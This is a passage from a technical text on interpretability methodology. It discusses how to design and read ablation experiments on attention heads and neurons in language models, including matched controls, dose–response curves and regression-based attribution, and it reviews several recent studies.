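The 144-head example shows how scoring importance on the target task would hide a role effect. In the version with this effect, ablating an important named head raises loss by 0.15 nats on copying and by 0.10 nats on text where copying plays no part. A researcher who scored heads on copying would match each of these heads with a control that also raises copying loss by 0.15 nats when ablated. The gap between the two sets would then be zero, however strong the role. Any difference at larger budgets could come only from interactions between heads.

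Saha Roy measured general importance at places where the model was not writing a code. In the main measurement, a head's importance is how much replacing its output with its average reduces the model's preference for the character it wrote over the alternatives. The comparison measurement used 20 random places in each of 100 stretches of the model's reasoning and treated a randomly chosen letter as the correct one. Of the 1,600 heads, 309 had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one, so more than a third influenced the model's preference among letters even when it was not writing a code.

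To discount heads that matter everywhere, Saha Roy ranked heads by

$$I_c = I - I_{\mathrm{NULL}},$$

where $I$ is the importance at real decisions and $I_{\mathrm{NULL}}$ the importance at the random places. This is simpler than matching, but it assumes that generic damage is equally large in both settings. If it were twice as large at real decisions, subtraction would remove only half of it. Matching works in either case, as long as the same factor applies to all components.

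The subtraction affected only the ranking, and the random control sets still matched the chosen heads only in number. For the choice of a code's first letter, removing the 100 top-ranked heads reduced the model's preference by 1.60 times its original size, which reversed it. Removing 100 random heads reduced it by 0.09 times its original size, but removing the 100 bottom-ranked heads reduced it by 1.57 times. Saha Roy explains that large bottom-ranked sets include heads with large generic effects, which the subtraction had pushed down the ranking. The random sets therefore gave far too low an estimate of the damage that removing heads without the claimed role can do.

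Another test did separate the top 100 heads from the bottom 100. Copying the top heads' outputs into a run on a different patient's summary restored 0.96 of the original choice, while copying the bottom heads' outputs pushed the model away from it (−0.33). This supports the claim about the top heads independently of the ablation result.

### When importance follows from the role

A component may be important in general because of its role. For example, ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a head that copies earlier words helps predict it. Matching on importance measured on such text then removes part of the role's effect from the comparison.

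Suppose a fifth of the scoring text can be predicted by copying. Each important named head now scores 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11 nats. A control with the same score and no copying role raises the loss by 0.11 nats on every kind of text, so the gap on copying is 0.04 nats instead of 0.05. The gap shrinks as the share of copying in the scoring text grows, and it disappears when the text consists entirely of copying.

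This error makes the test conservative, since it hides real effects without creating false ones. Scoring on text that contains little copying reduces the error, but some roles are useful on nearly any text. One example might be a head that passes information from each word to the next. Its general importance may come almost entirely from that role, in which case no choice of text will separate the two.

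A matching variable can also be so closely tied to the role being tested that hardly any components match on it without having the role. Cho and colleagues identified single-word features by how closely the direction each feature writes to the residual stream aligns with the model's initial vector for a word. This alignment might itself cause the damage, so they also looked for controls with nearly the same alignment but no single-word behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical feature had at most two such controls among 16,384 features. In the four layers they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, it had none.

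They used the closest available features instead. In one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-word feature lowered the word's logit by 1.908 on average, while removing one of these controls lowered it by 1.318. Controls matched on activity had a median effect of about −0.001 across the model's layers. The single-word features still did significantly more damage than the closest controls in eight of the nine layers tested across the two models. The closest controls may have a large effect because removing an aligned feature does damage whatever its role, or because they partly represent the same word. In the second case, matching on alignment removes some of the role's effect from the comparison.

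### When the score is noisy

Noise in the score makes matching incomplete and, unlike the previous two problems, can make a role effect appear where there is none. Suppose true importance averages 0.10 nats for the named heads and 0.06 for the other heads, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. No head has a special role, and ablating a head does damage equal to its true importance. The researcher sees only an estimate of that importance, with random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.02.

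Suppose a named head and a control both score 0.08. The named head's score is below its group's average, partly by chance, so its true importance is probably about 0.09. The control's score is above its group's average, also partly by chance, so its true importance is probably about 0.07. If both distributions are normal, this 0.02 difference in true importance remains at every matched score. Over 20 heads, it adds up to 0.4 nats of apparent role effect, half of what there would be without matching.

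The fraction of the original difference that remains is one minus the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation within each group that is real. Reliability is 0.5 in this example, but scoring on four times as much text would halve the error and raise it to 0.8, leaving a difference of 0.16 nats. Narrower strata wouldn't help, because the two heads already have identical scores.

A researcher can estimate a score's reliability by computing it for every component on two separate halves of the text and correlating the results within each group. This detects only random error. A weight norm is the same every time, but if it is a poor guide to how much a head matters, matching on it still leaves most of the confounding in place. The amount left depends on the correlation $r$ between the score and true importance, and in the simplest case the fraction is $1 - r^2$. If the rank correlations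 that Chen and colleagues report could be read as values of $r$, a score at the bottom of their range (0.72) would leave about 48 percent of the confounding and one at the top (0.96) about 8 percent. These figures are rough because the measured damage also contains noise and rank correlations don't convert exactly to $r$.

### A practical rule

Researchers should keep the target task out of the importance score and report results under more than one score. Single ablation is usually the best main score for heads because it measures the same kind of damage as the sweep. Scoring on several unrelated tasks is safer than scoring on one, since a head that matters only for arithmetic would look generally important if arithmetic were the only task used.

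The additional scores should have different weaknesses. *Borrowed Geometry* also matched heads on how much their activation varied, and the ratio was again 2.8. But this produced the same three control heads as matching on activation size, so the agreement added no evidence. Gradient attribution would have been a more useful second score, because it accounts for how later layers respond.

It is best to choose all the scores before looking at the target results, so that nobody can pick the most favourable one afterwards. If the gap stays about the same under each score, the result doesn't depend much on how importance was defined. In *Borrowed Geometry*, the gap ranged from 7.7 to 34.4 points. When it varies that much, the researcher should report the whole range and the number of controls behind each figure. Researchers can also match on several scores at once, but each added score leaves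 fewer components that qualify as controls.

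## Reading the dose–response curve

At each budget, a sweep measures the damage from ablating the named components and the damage from ablating the random controls. Plotting each against the amount ablated gives a dose–response curve. The term comes from pharmacology, where it describes how a response changes with the amount of a drug. The shape of each curve depends partly on the network and partly on the researcher's choices, including the unit on the horizontal axis.

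### Four measures of dose

The simplest measure of dose is the number of components ablated. It works well for comparing sets within one model but less well across models of different sizes, because 20 heads are 14 percent of the heads in a model with 144 and only 6 percent in one with 324. Dividing by the total number of components gives the share ablated, which makes such models easier to compare. Neither measure reflects how much the components matter.

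A third option is summed importance, the total importance score of everything in the mask. On this axis the named and random sets don't have to be the same size. In the version of the 144-head example without a role effect, the 20 named heads have a summed importance of 1.64 nats, and it takes about 60 heads drawn at random from the others to reach the same total. The named curve rises three times as fast as the random one when plotted against the number of heads, but the two curves coincide when plotted against summed importance, as they should if all the damage is generic. The drawback is that ablating 60 heads disturbs the network in more places than ablating 20, so if heads interact, equal summed importance may not mean equal generic damage.

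The dose can also be a scaling factor $\alpha$. The researcher keeps the same components at every dose and multiplies their output by $\alpha$, where 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 ablates the components and 2 doubles their output. With values above 1, the researcher can also test whether strengthening the components strengthens the behaviour, which ablation can't show.

### Nested sets and fresh draws

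In a nested design, each budget keeps the components already ablated and adds more, so the step from $k$ to $k+1$ measures the effect of ablating one more component when the first $k$ are already off. Morcos and colleagues built their random curves this way. The alternative is to draw a fresh random set at every budget. For random sets, both designs have the same curve on average, but individual curves look different. If an important head happens to be ablated early, a nested curve usually stays high from then on. Neighbouring points on a nested curve are also similar, because a set of 50 heads and the next set of 51 share 50 heads. Treating fifty such points as fifty independent results overstates the evidence. Fresh draws avoid this problem, but they give no complete control curve to rank against the named one.

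*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* uses nested sets of named heads and draws new random sets at each size. The study compares language models with people on everyday problems, such as whether Chicago is still north of someone who has turned around. The researchers scored each head by the effect on the answer of swapping in its activity from a prompt with different content (a mountain in place of a painting), and again using a prompt with a different relation (south in place of north). They ranked the heads by the difference between the two scores, with "content-sensitive" heads at one end and "abstraction-sensitive" heads at the other. They then set the outputs of the top $k$ heads at each end to zero, for every $k$ up to half of the model's heads. At each $k$ they also ablated five new random sets of $k$ heads from outside both groups.

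The outcome measure was the correlation between the model's preference for the right answer and human accuracy. In gemma-4-12b, this correlation fell as soon as content-sensitive heads were removed, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random ones. A spline regression, which fits a flexible curve across the ablation budgets, gave a coefficient of −0.21 for content-sensitive heads relative to random heads in this model, and −0.124 across 15 models.

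The controls match the named heads only in number. Content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, so some of the difference between those two curves may come from depth. The control pool also excludes both ends of the ranking, which may leave many heads that have little effect on these problems, because a head whose two scores are nearly equal will often score low on both. But ablating the abstraction-sensitive heads, which come from one end of the same ranking, did little harm, so an extreme position in the ranking does not alone produce the drop.

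The pool also shrinks as the budget grows. In a model with $H$ heads, $H - 2k$ lie outside both groups, so once $k$ exceeds a third of the heads, too few remain for a control that follows this rule. Just below that point, the five draws must share most of their heads, and a narrow confidence interval there would reflect that overlap.

### What simple structures predict

The average random curve has a predictable shape if the damage has a simple structure. Suppose one of 144 heads is critical. Ablating it costs 3 nats, and ablating any of the others costs nothing. A random set of $k$ heads includes the critical one with probability $k/144$, so the average damage is

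$$\mathbb{E}[D(R_k)] = \frac{3k}{144}.$$

The average damage rises in a straight line with the budget, from 0.25 nats at 12 heads to 1.5 nats at 72. No single run gives either value, because each run does either 0 or 3 nats of damage, and the line reflects only how often the random set includes the critical head. If each of the 144 heads contributed 1/48 of a nat instead, the average would follow the same line, but every run would fall exactly on it.

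Now suppose that two heads back each other up, so that the 3 nats are lost only when both are off. The probability that a random set contains both is

$$\frac{k}{144} \cdot \frac{k-1}{143} = \frac{k(k-1)}{144 \times 143},$$

which is 0.6 percent at a budget of 12 and 25 percent at 72. The average curve starts almost flat and then bends upwards, roughly with the square of the budget. With three such backups it would rise roughly with the cube.

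A curve bends the other way if the behaviour needs several heads at once, so that losing any one of them does all the damage. With five essential heads, 36 percent of random sets of 12 heads contain at least one, and 97 percent of random sets of 72 do. The table gives the average damage in nats.

| Structure | 12 heads off | 36 heads off | 72 heads off | Damage in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
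| All heads cost the same | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | Equal to the average |
| One critical head | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0 or 3 |
| Two heads that back each other up | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0 or 3 |
| Five heads, all essential | 1.07 | 2.30 | 2.91 | 0 or 3 |

The first two rows have identical averages, so a plot of the average cannot distinguish damage spread over the whole network from damage concentrated in one head. The two cases differ in how much the results vary across runs. At a budget of 12, the standard deviation is zero when ablating any head does the same damage and 0.83 nats when one head is critical.

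The usual error bar doesn't solve this, because it shows only how precisely the researcher knows the average. With 250 random sets of 12 heads, the 95 percent confidence interval for the one-critical-head model would run from about 0.15 to 0.35 nats, but none of the runs would fall in that range. It is better to plot every run, or at least report the share of runs above some level of damage. The problem is worse with fewer draws. With five random sets of 12 heads, there is a 65 percent chance that all five would miss the critical head and the control would look harmless.

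Concentrated damage also limits how low the rank p-value can go. Suppose a named set of 12 heads includes the critical one, and the researcher draws controls from all 144 heads. About 8 percent of the controls will also include it and do the same damage, so the p-value will settle near 0.08 however many controls the researcher draws. With seven named heads it would settle just under 0.05, so ablating more heads can make a real effect harder to detect.

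The shape of an average curve is only weak evidence about structure. A curve can also flatten because the metric has reached its floor, or bend upwards because mild generic damage becomes severe once enough of the network is gone.

### When a gradient supports a causal claim

Epidemiologists have long treated a dose–response gradient as evidence of causation. Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?* (1965), listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, including a "biological gradient". His example was that death rates from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which adds a good deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of it more often than non-smokers. He did not regard any of the nine as proof, or as necessary.

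Paul Rosenbaum, a statistician, examined this criterion in *Does a dose-response relationship reduce sensitivity to hidden bias?* (2003). He pointed out that a treatment can have a dramatic effect without a dose–response gradient, and that a hidden bias can produce a gradient when the treatment does nothing. A gradient may or may not make a particular study less sensitive to hidden bias, depending on the data. A researcher can check by calculating how large a bias would have to be to explain the result.

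In an ablation, unlike in a study of smokers, the researcher sets the dose, so there is little doubt that switching off the components caused the drop. It is less clear why these components caused it. If they matter more in general than the random ones, the difference in importance is a confounder that grows with every component added. In the 144-head example without a role effect, importance alone makes the gap between the named set and random sets of the same size grow almost in proportion to the budget, from 0.27 nats at a budget of 5 to 0.55 at 10 and 1.09 at 20.

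A steep curve for the named components is therefore weak evidence that they play the proposed role, even if the curve for random components is flat. The better evidence is a gap between the named curve and the curve for controls matched on importance, because matching at every budget removes importance as a confounder. In the same example, that gap is zero at every budget. But matching often gets worse at larger budgets as the controls run out, and differences in importance can then widen the gap.

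Even with well-matched random sets, the gap need not grow steadily as more heads are ablated. It is zero when no heads are ablated, and it closes again once ablating the random sets also destroys the behaviour. If one named head is solely responsible for the behaviour and comes first in the ranking, the gap appears when that head is ablated and then stays level, so the lack of a gradient is not evidence against the head's role. A gradient is most useful when the claim predicts its shape in advance, for example that each of ten named heads contributes about equally.

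### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the named set consists of neurons chosen because they are active across different kinds of prompt. A neuron here means any single row or column of a weight matrix in the attention heads or MLPs, which is broader than the usual meaning. Ji and colleagues gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a problem in Chinese. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four prompts, then switched off a growing share from the top of the list until the model failed. They called the resulting set keystone neurons. Selecting with different prompts gave mostly the same neurons.

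In all 19 models, ablating the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming). The sets were tiny. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 1.2 million neurons by this count, and ablating 90 keystone neurons was enough to do this. Ablating 90 random neurons hardly changed its scores.

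In an appendix, Ji and colleagues asked how many random neurons they would have to ablate to do the same damage. The table shows part of the sweep, with perplexity measured on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower values are better.

| Neurons ablated in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | MATH500 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 11.8 |
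| 1,408 random | 0.705 | 0.478 | 12.0 |
| 4,288 random | 0.698 | 0.404 | 12.3 |
| 8,576 random | 0.579 | 0.220 | 14.9 |
| 14,272 random | 0.497 | 0.130 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 random | 0.214 | 0 | 142 |
| 71,936 random | 0.186 | 0 | 447 |
| 100,800 random | 0.044 | 0 | 1,647 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 522 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that random ablation has to approach 10 percent of all neurons before every benchmark reaches zero. Their largest random set has 144,064 neurons, 1,600 times as many as the keystone set. They label it 10 percent, but it is 11.6 percent of the total they give elsewhere. The number of random neurons needed to match the damage from ablating the keystone set depends on the outcome measured. MATH500 and EvalPlus reach zero at 43,136 random neurons, while interpolating between the perplexities puts the match at about 75,000, or roughly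 800 times the keystone set. Perplexity gives the better comparison here because a score of zero cannot show further damage. They also give only one figure per set size, with no spread, and scores on MATH500 and MGSM are both slightly higher with 14,272 neurons off than with 11,392.

As in the model with one critical head, small random sets usually miss the components that matter. A random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1 percent chance of including even one of the 90 keystone neurons. If the random sets in the sweep could include them, a set of 14,272 would contain one on average and a set of 144,064 about ten. The curve's flat start is therefore weak evidence about how much damage ablating important neurons does.

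Ji and colleagues tried stronger controls. Ablating random neurons from a single type of weight matrix did limited harm. Ablating neurons with large weights did more harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered MMLU from 0.757 to 0.452 and MATH500 from 0.748 to 0.108, while ablating random neurons lowered them only to 0.745 and 0.688. But only ablating the keystone neurons brought every score to zero. In two models, replacing each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and weight matrix also caused complete failure, so the result does not depend on setting outputs to zero.

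Ablating these neurons is an extreme case of generic damage. Someone looking for mathematics neurons could ablate them, see the MATH500 score fall to zero and find that no random set of the same size had a comparable effect. Someone looking for programming or Chinese neurons would get the same result. Matching on importance would expose the problem, since there would be few or no other neurons of equal importance to serve as controls.

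### Random sets that did harm

Some random ablations in the keystone study also did considerable damage. Ablating random neurons, equal in number to the keystone set, lowered the MATH500 score from 0.942 to 0.638 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.946 to 0.580 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Seven of the 19 models lost more than 0.13, and all seven were either Qwen3 models or smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. None of the other 12 lost more than 0.06. Some of the seven write long solutions, which may give small errors more chances to spread, though Ji and colleagues did not test this.

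In Qwen3-8B, ablating 126 random neurons changed scores on the other three benchmarks by less than 0.02, so the random set looked like a set of mathematics neurons. Comparing the target task with unrelated tasks would have supported the claim that these were mathematics neurons. Only testing more random sets could have shown that many sets have the same effect.

The damage also varied with the text used to measure it. In Gemma-3-1B-PT, removing the random set raised perplexity on C4 from 313 to 3,069 but lowered it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 347 to 123. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing the random set raised perplexity on C4 from 69 to 501, almost as high as the 521 reached by removing the keystone neurons. Benchmark accuracy differed clearly between the two sets, since the model still scored 0.458 on MMLU without the random set but scored zero without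 the keystone neurons.

### A flat curve in a model of cells

A flat curve can mean either that the components don't matter for the outcome or that the intervention failed to reach it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tried to distinguish these explanations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Biologists have used attention in such models to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory pairs from the TRRUST database, then ablated them starting with the highest-ranked.

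The outcome measure was how well the model predicted which genes change activity when an experimenter suppresses a given gene. Kendiukhov scored this over 280 suppressed genes using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Heads ablated in Geneformer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

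The drop for the 20 random heads was statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁸), while none of the drops for the top-ranked heads was. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones. But the difference between the top 20 and the random 20 is only 0.006 in absolute terms, small enough that variation across other random sets could easily matter.

Kendiukhov also confirmed that the interventions changed the model's internal states. The maximum cosine distance between the original and altered states ranged from 0.023 to 0.190, where 0 would mean no change in direction. At the same budget, ablating the top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as ablating random heads. These measurements rule out the simplest failure, in which the ablation code does nothing.

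They do not establish that the change could affect the outcome. The baseline of 0.704 is also the figure Kendiukhov reports for predictions read from attention in layer 13. If the outcome in the ablation experiments was also read from layer 13, removing anything in a later layer cannot alter it, because information flows only forwards. This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14, or the MLP in layer 15, left the AUROC exactly at its baseline. The regulatory signal was strongest in late layers, so some of the top-ranked heads may have been unable to affect the outcome, while a random set would usually include early heads that could. Matching the random heads by layer would have tested this explanation.

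### Scaling heads up and down

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied how language models connect a cultural item with an identity, using a scaling factor as the dose. In a typical question, a festival is choosing between two equally experienced presenters for a talk on Feng Shui, and the possible answers are the Chinese person, the Caucasian American, or either. Binding strength is how much more a model leans towards naming one person when the options include the related identity than when an unrelated identity replaces it. Floro and Benedetto measured it on 847 pairs of prompts.

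They picked two or three heads per model by how the heads attend from the identities to the item. They then cut only the attention from the related identity to the item, which lowered binding strength by 9 to 23 percent across eight models. For a graded version they set each head's output to

$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}} - o_{\text{KO}}),$$

where $o_{\text{normal}}$ is the usual output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ the output with that attention cut. The table gives the percentage change in binding strength for the four instruction-tuned models.

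| $\alpha$ | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | −13 | −16 | −12 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −5 | −5 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8 | +5 | +2 | +8 |
| 3 | +9 | +7 | −2 | +11 |

Weakening the heads' contribution weakened the behaviour, and strengthening it usually strengthened the behaviour. Generic damage doesn't easily explain this pattern, because moving a component's output away from normal in either direction should disrupt the network. Ji and colleagues did see disruption in both directions when they rescaled keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell steeply whether they amplified or weakened those neurons, but they could rescale random neurons over a much wider range without such a loss.

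The response to amplification is far from proportional. If binding strength changed linearly with $\alpha$, the 23 percent loss at $\alpha = 0$ in Mistral-7B would imply gains of 23 percent at $\alpha = 2$ and 46 percent at $\alpha = 3$, but the measured gains were 8 and 9 percent. In Llama, the effect reverses at $\alpha = 3$ and binding falls below its normal level. Floro and Benedetto suggest that the Llama heads do more to retrieve cultural knowledge than to apply it. Alternatively, large enough amplification could disrupt the computation regardless of what the heads do.

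Their random control covers one end of the curve. For each instruction-tuned model, they cut the same kind of attention in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. The average change was within 0.2 percent of zero, and none of the 400 sets matched the effect of the named heads. They did not rescale random heads, so the amplified half of the curve has no control. The random heads may also attend little from the identity to the item, in which case cutting that attention removes almost nothing. A second control avoids this problem by cutting the named heads' attention from the unrelated identity to the item. This raised binding strength by 5 to 6 percent, the opposite of the main effect.

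High doses also reduce specificity. When the models generated answers to the full benchmark, setting $\alpha$ to 2 raised accuracy on cultural questions by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points and lowered it on neutral questions, such as one about cryptocurrency trading, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. With $\alpha$ at 5, accuracy on neutral questions fell by 1.9 to 5.0 points. Accuracy on cultural questions was highest at the highest dose, so measuring only those questions would have hidden this loss.

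### Curves that reach the floor early

Xu used a selectivity threshold as the dose. A head's selectivity is how strongly it attends to the token it should copy, relative to attention spread evenly over the other positions. Lowering the threshold adds heads to the ablated set, so each set contains the ones before it. The same threshold can select different numbers of heads in different models. Xu calls the results ablation-floor curves because the aim is to find the threshold at which copying stops.

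In OLMo 1B, turning off two heads with a selectivity above 100 cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 percent, and turning off more heads, down to a threshold of 10, brought no further drop. In OLMoE, turning off the four heads mentioned earlier, all with a selectivity above 30, stopped copying altogether. Accuracy in Pythia 1B declined more gradually, from 4.05 percent to 0.25 with three heads off, 0.05 with six and zero with eleven. Xu interprets the shapes of these curves as different ways of dividing the same work, with two highly specialised heads in OLMo 1B and a larger group of less specialised heads in Pythia 1B.

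The first steps are clear, but the later ones rest on very few correct answers. The test had 2,000 sequences, so 4.05 percent is 81 correct answers, 0.25 percent is five and 0.05 percent is one. The case for a larger group in Pythia 1B depends on the difference between five correct answers and none. Accuracy in Pythia 410M declines more slowly, and the decline is easier to measure. It falls from 3.7 percent to 0.85 percent with three heads off, 0.10 percent with eight and zero with eleven.

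In Pythia 1B, with three heads off, the named set scored 0.25 percent and a random set from the same layers scored 4.40, a gap of about four points. With eleven off, the named set scored zero and the eight additional random sets averaged 8.02, a gap of eight points. The named set's score could fall by only another 0.25 points, so nearly all of the increase in the gap came from the random sets, whose removal improved copying on average. A plot of the gap alone would have shown a strong gradient without showing that the random sets caused most of it.

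## Estimating single-component effects from random masks

A sweep measures the damage from ablating several components together, but similar runs can also show how much each component contributes. A researcher ablates many random groups, records the model's score after each, and fits a regression that assigns one effect to every component. Effects fitted on unrelated text can serve as importance scores, while effects fitted on the target behaviour estimate the damage that a claim about a component's role has to explain.

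### The regression

The model is

$$y_i = b + \sum_j m_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the score in run $i$, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if component $j$ is on in that run and 0 if it is off. The effect $x_j$ is how much the score falls when component $j$ is turned off, $b$ is the predicted score with everything off, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Some papers use 1 for off, which reverses the sign of the effects and makes $b$ the predicted score of the intact network.

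Suppose a model has four heads and the score is the log-probability of the correct word. A researcher runs the model intact, with each of the six pairs of heads turned off, and with all four turned off.

| Heads off | Mask | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2.1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −1.5 |
| 1 and 4 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1.7 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −1.1 |
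| 2 and 4 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −1.3 |
| 3 and 4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | −0.7 |
| All | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −2.3 |

The mean is −0.9 nats across the four runs with head 1 on and −1.9 nats across the four with it off, so its effect is 1.0 nats. The same subtraction gives 0.6 for head 2, zero for head 3 and 0.2 for head 4. Simple averages are enough here because each other head is off in two of the four runs with head 1 on and two of the four with it off. Random masks are rarely this balanced, and least-squares regression corrects for the imbalance.

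Each run helps estimate the effect of every head. If the scores have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, each effect in this design has a standard error of 0.71$\sigma$. Four intact runs on fresh text plus one single ablation per head also take eight runs, but give a standard error of 1.12$\sigma$.

If every mask switches off the same number of heads, the regression can't determine the overall level of the effects. On the six pairs alone, effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2 with $b = -2.3$ fit exactly as well as effects of 1.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 with $b = -2.5$. The intact run rules out the second solution, which predicts a score of −0.3 for it instead of −0.5. A researcher who always switches off the same number of heads should therefore include the intact model or interpret only the differences between heads' effects.

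### COAR

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced the general form of this method, called COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR estimates a separate set of effects for each input. For the paper's image classifiers, the score is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

| Model | Components | Share off per mask | Masks |
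|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Each component was off in 5,000 to 10,000 masks. Shah and colleagues then drew new masks, predicted the score for each by adding up the fitted effects, and correlated the predictions with the real scores. COAR's predictions were more accurate on average than those of four other methods, including single ablation and a gradient approximation to it, in all three models and at every share of components they tested. One likely reason is that single ablation measures a component's effect in an otherwise intact network, whereas these masks switch off hundreds or thousands of components at once.

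Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an additive model is technically wrong for a network whose components interact, but they justify it by how well it predicts the results of new ablations.

### Finding a few critical heads

Running a large language model through a benchmark 50,000 times would be very expensive. Bair and colleagues use fewer masks than there are heads, which leaves infinitely many sets of effects that fit the data exactly. They narrow these down with two assumptions. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much to a given task. The second is additivity, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. They then fit the effects with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients:

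$$\min_{b,\,x}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j m_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|.$$

In the four-head example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ lowers each effect by 0.2 nats, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. Lasso therefore helps find the important heads but underestimates their effects, so a researcher should measure those effects afterwards by direct ablation. In a balanced design, the penalty subtracts $\lambda / [p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which a head is off. If each head were off in 2 percent of runs, the same penalty would subtract about 2.6 nats, so the penalty needs adjusting whenever the masks become sparser or denser.

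If $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add, the number of masks needed is about $k \log(N/k)$ times a constant, according to compressed sensing theory. For five critical heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 before multiplying by the constant, and doubling the total number of heads adds only 3.5. Bair and colleagues treat the formula as informal motivation and used 100 to 400 masks in practice.

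They compared the method with two slower ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Greedy search removes the head whose removal lowers performance most, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats this until it has removed five. Single ablation, which needs less compute than greedy search, removes each head on its own and selects the five whose removal lowers performance most. The table shows how many percentage points performance fell when the five chosen heads were removed. For swearing, performance is the number of swear words the model produces when asked for them, as a percentage of the number it produced with all heads intact.

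| Method | Evaluations | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single ablation | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Independent random masks | 100–400 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| Balanced masks | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |
| Balanced masks, average of three seeds | 100–200 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |

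Balanced masks did about as well as single ablation on mathematics and programming, with a tenth to a fifth of the evaluations. The last row, which Bair and colleagues report separately, is less favourable. It also weakens the case for balanced masks over independent ones, because the two kinds of mask differ by 8.9 points on GSM8K, while results with balanced masks had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across seeds.

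The evaluation counts also leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at three densities, which takes 1,800 evaluations, or 900 if the smaller designs reuse masks from the larger ones. This is far fewer than greedy search needs, but not meaningfully fewer than single ablation. The reduction is clearer when a researcher already knows which settings work.

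### Five heads, random heads and universal heads

Bair and colleagues repeated the experiment in six Llama and Qwen models. Removing five chosen heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22.8 to 60.5 points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3. For comparison, they removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, matching the chosen heads only in number. This lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

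The regression also identified heads that mattered to many tasks, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. Removing one of these, head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, cut accuracy from 78.5 to 1.2 percent on GSM8K, from 58.4 to zero on MBPP and from 68.0 to 23.2 on MMLU. The ablated model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime.

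A regression fitted to GSM8K alone can't distinguish a universal head from a mathematics head, since removing either lowers the score. Bair and colleagues separated them by looking at other tasks, and left the universal heads out of their task-specific sets. This filtering partly explains the small losses on general benchmarks. The random control doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of head either, because only about 1.5 percent of random sets of five would include one of the three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

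Even universal heads don't affect every task. Removing head 31 in layer 1 reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.3 percent to zero but changed MMLU by only 0.2 points. An importance score based on MMLU would have made this head look nearly irrelevant.

A matched comparison needs two such regressions, one for importance and one for the target task, preferably using separate masks. If both use the same masks, a combination of heads whose ablation breaks the network will distort both estimates in the same direction.

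### How many heads to switch off at once

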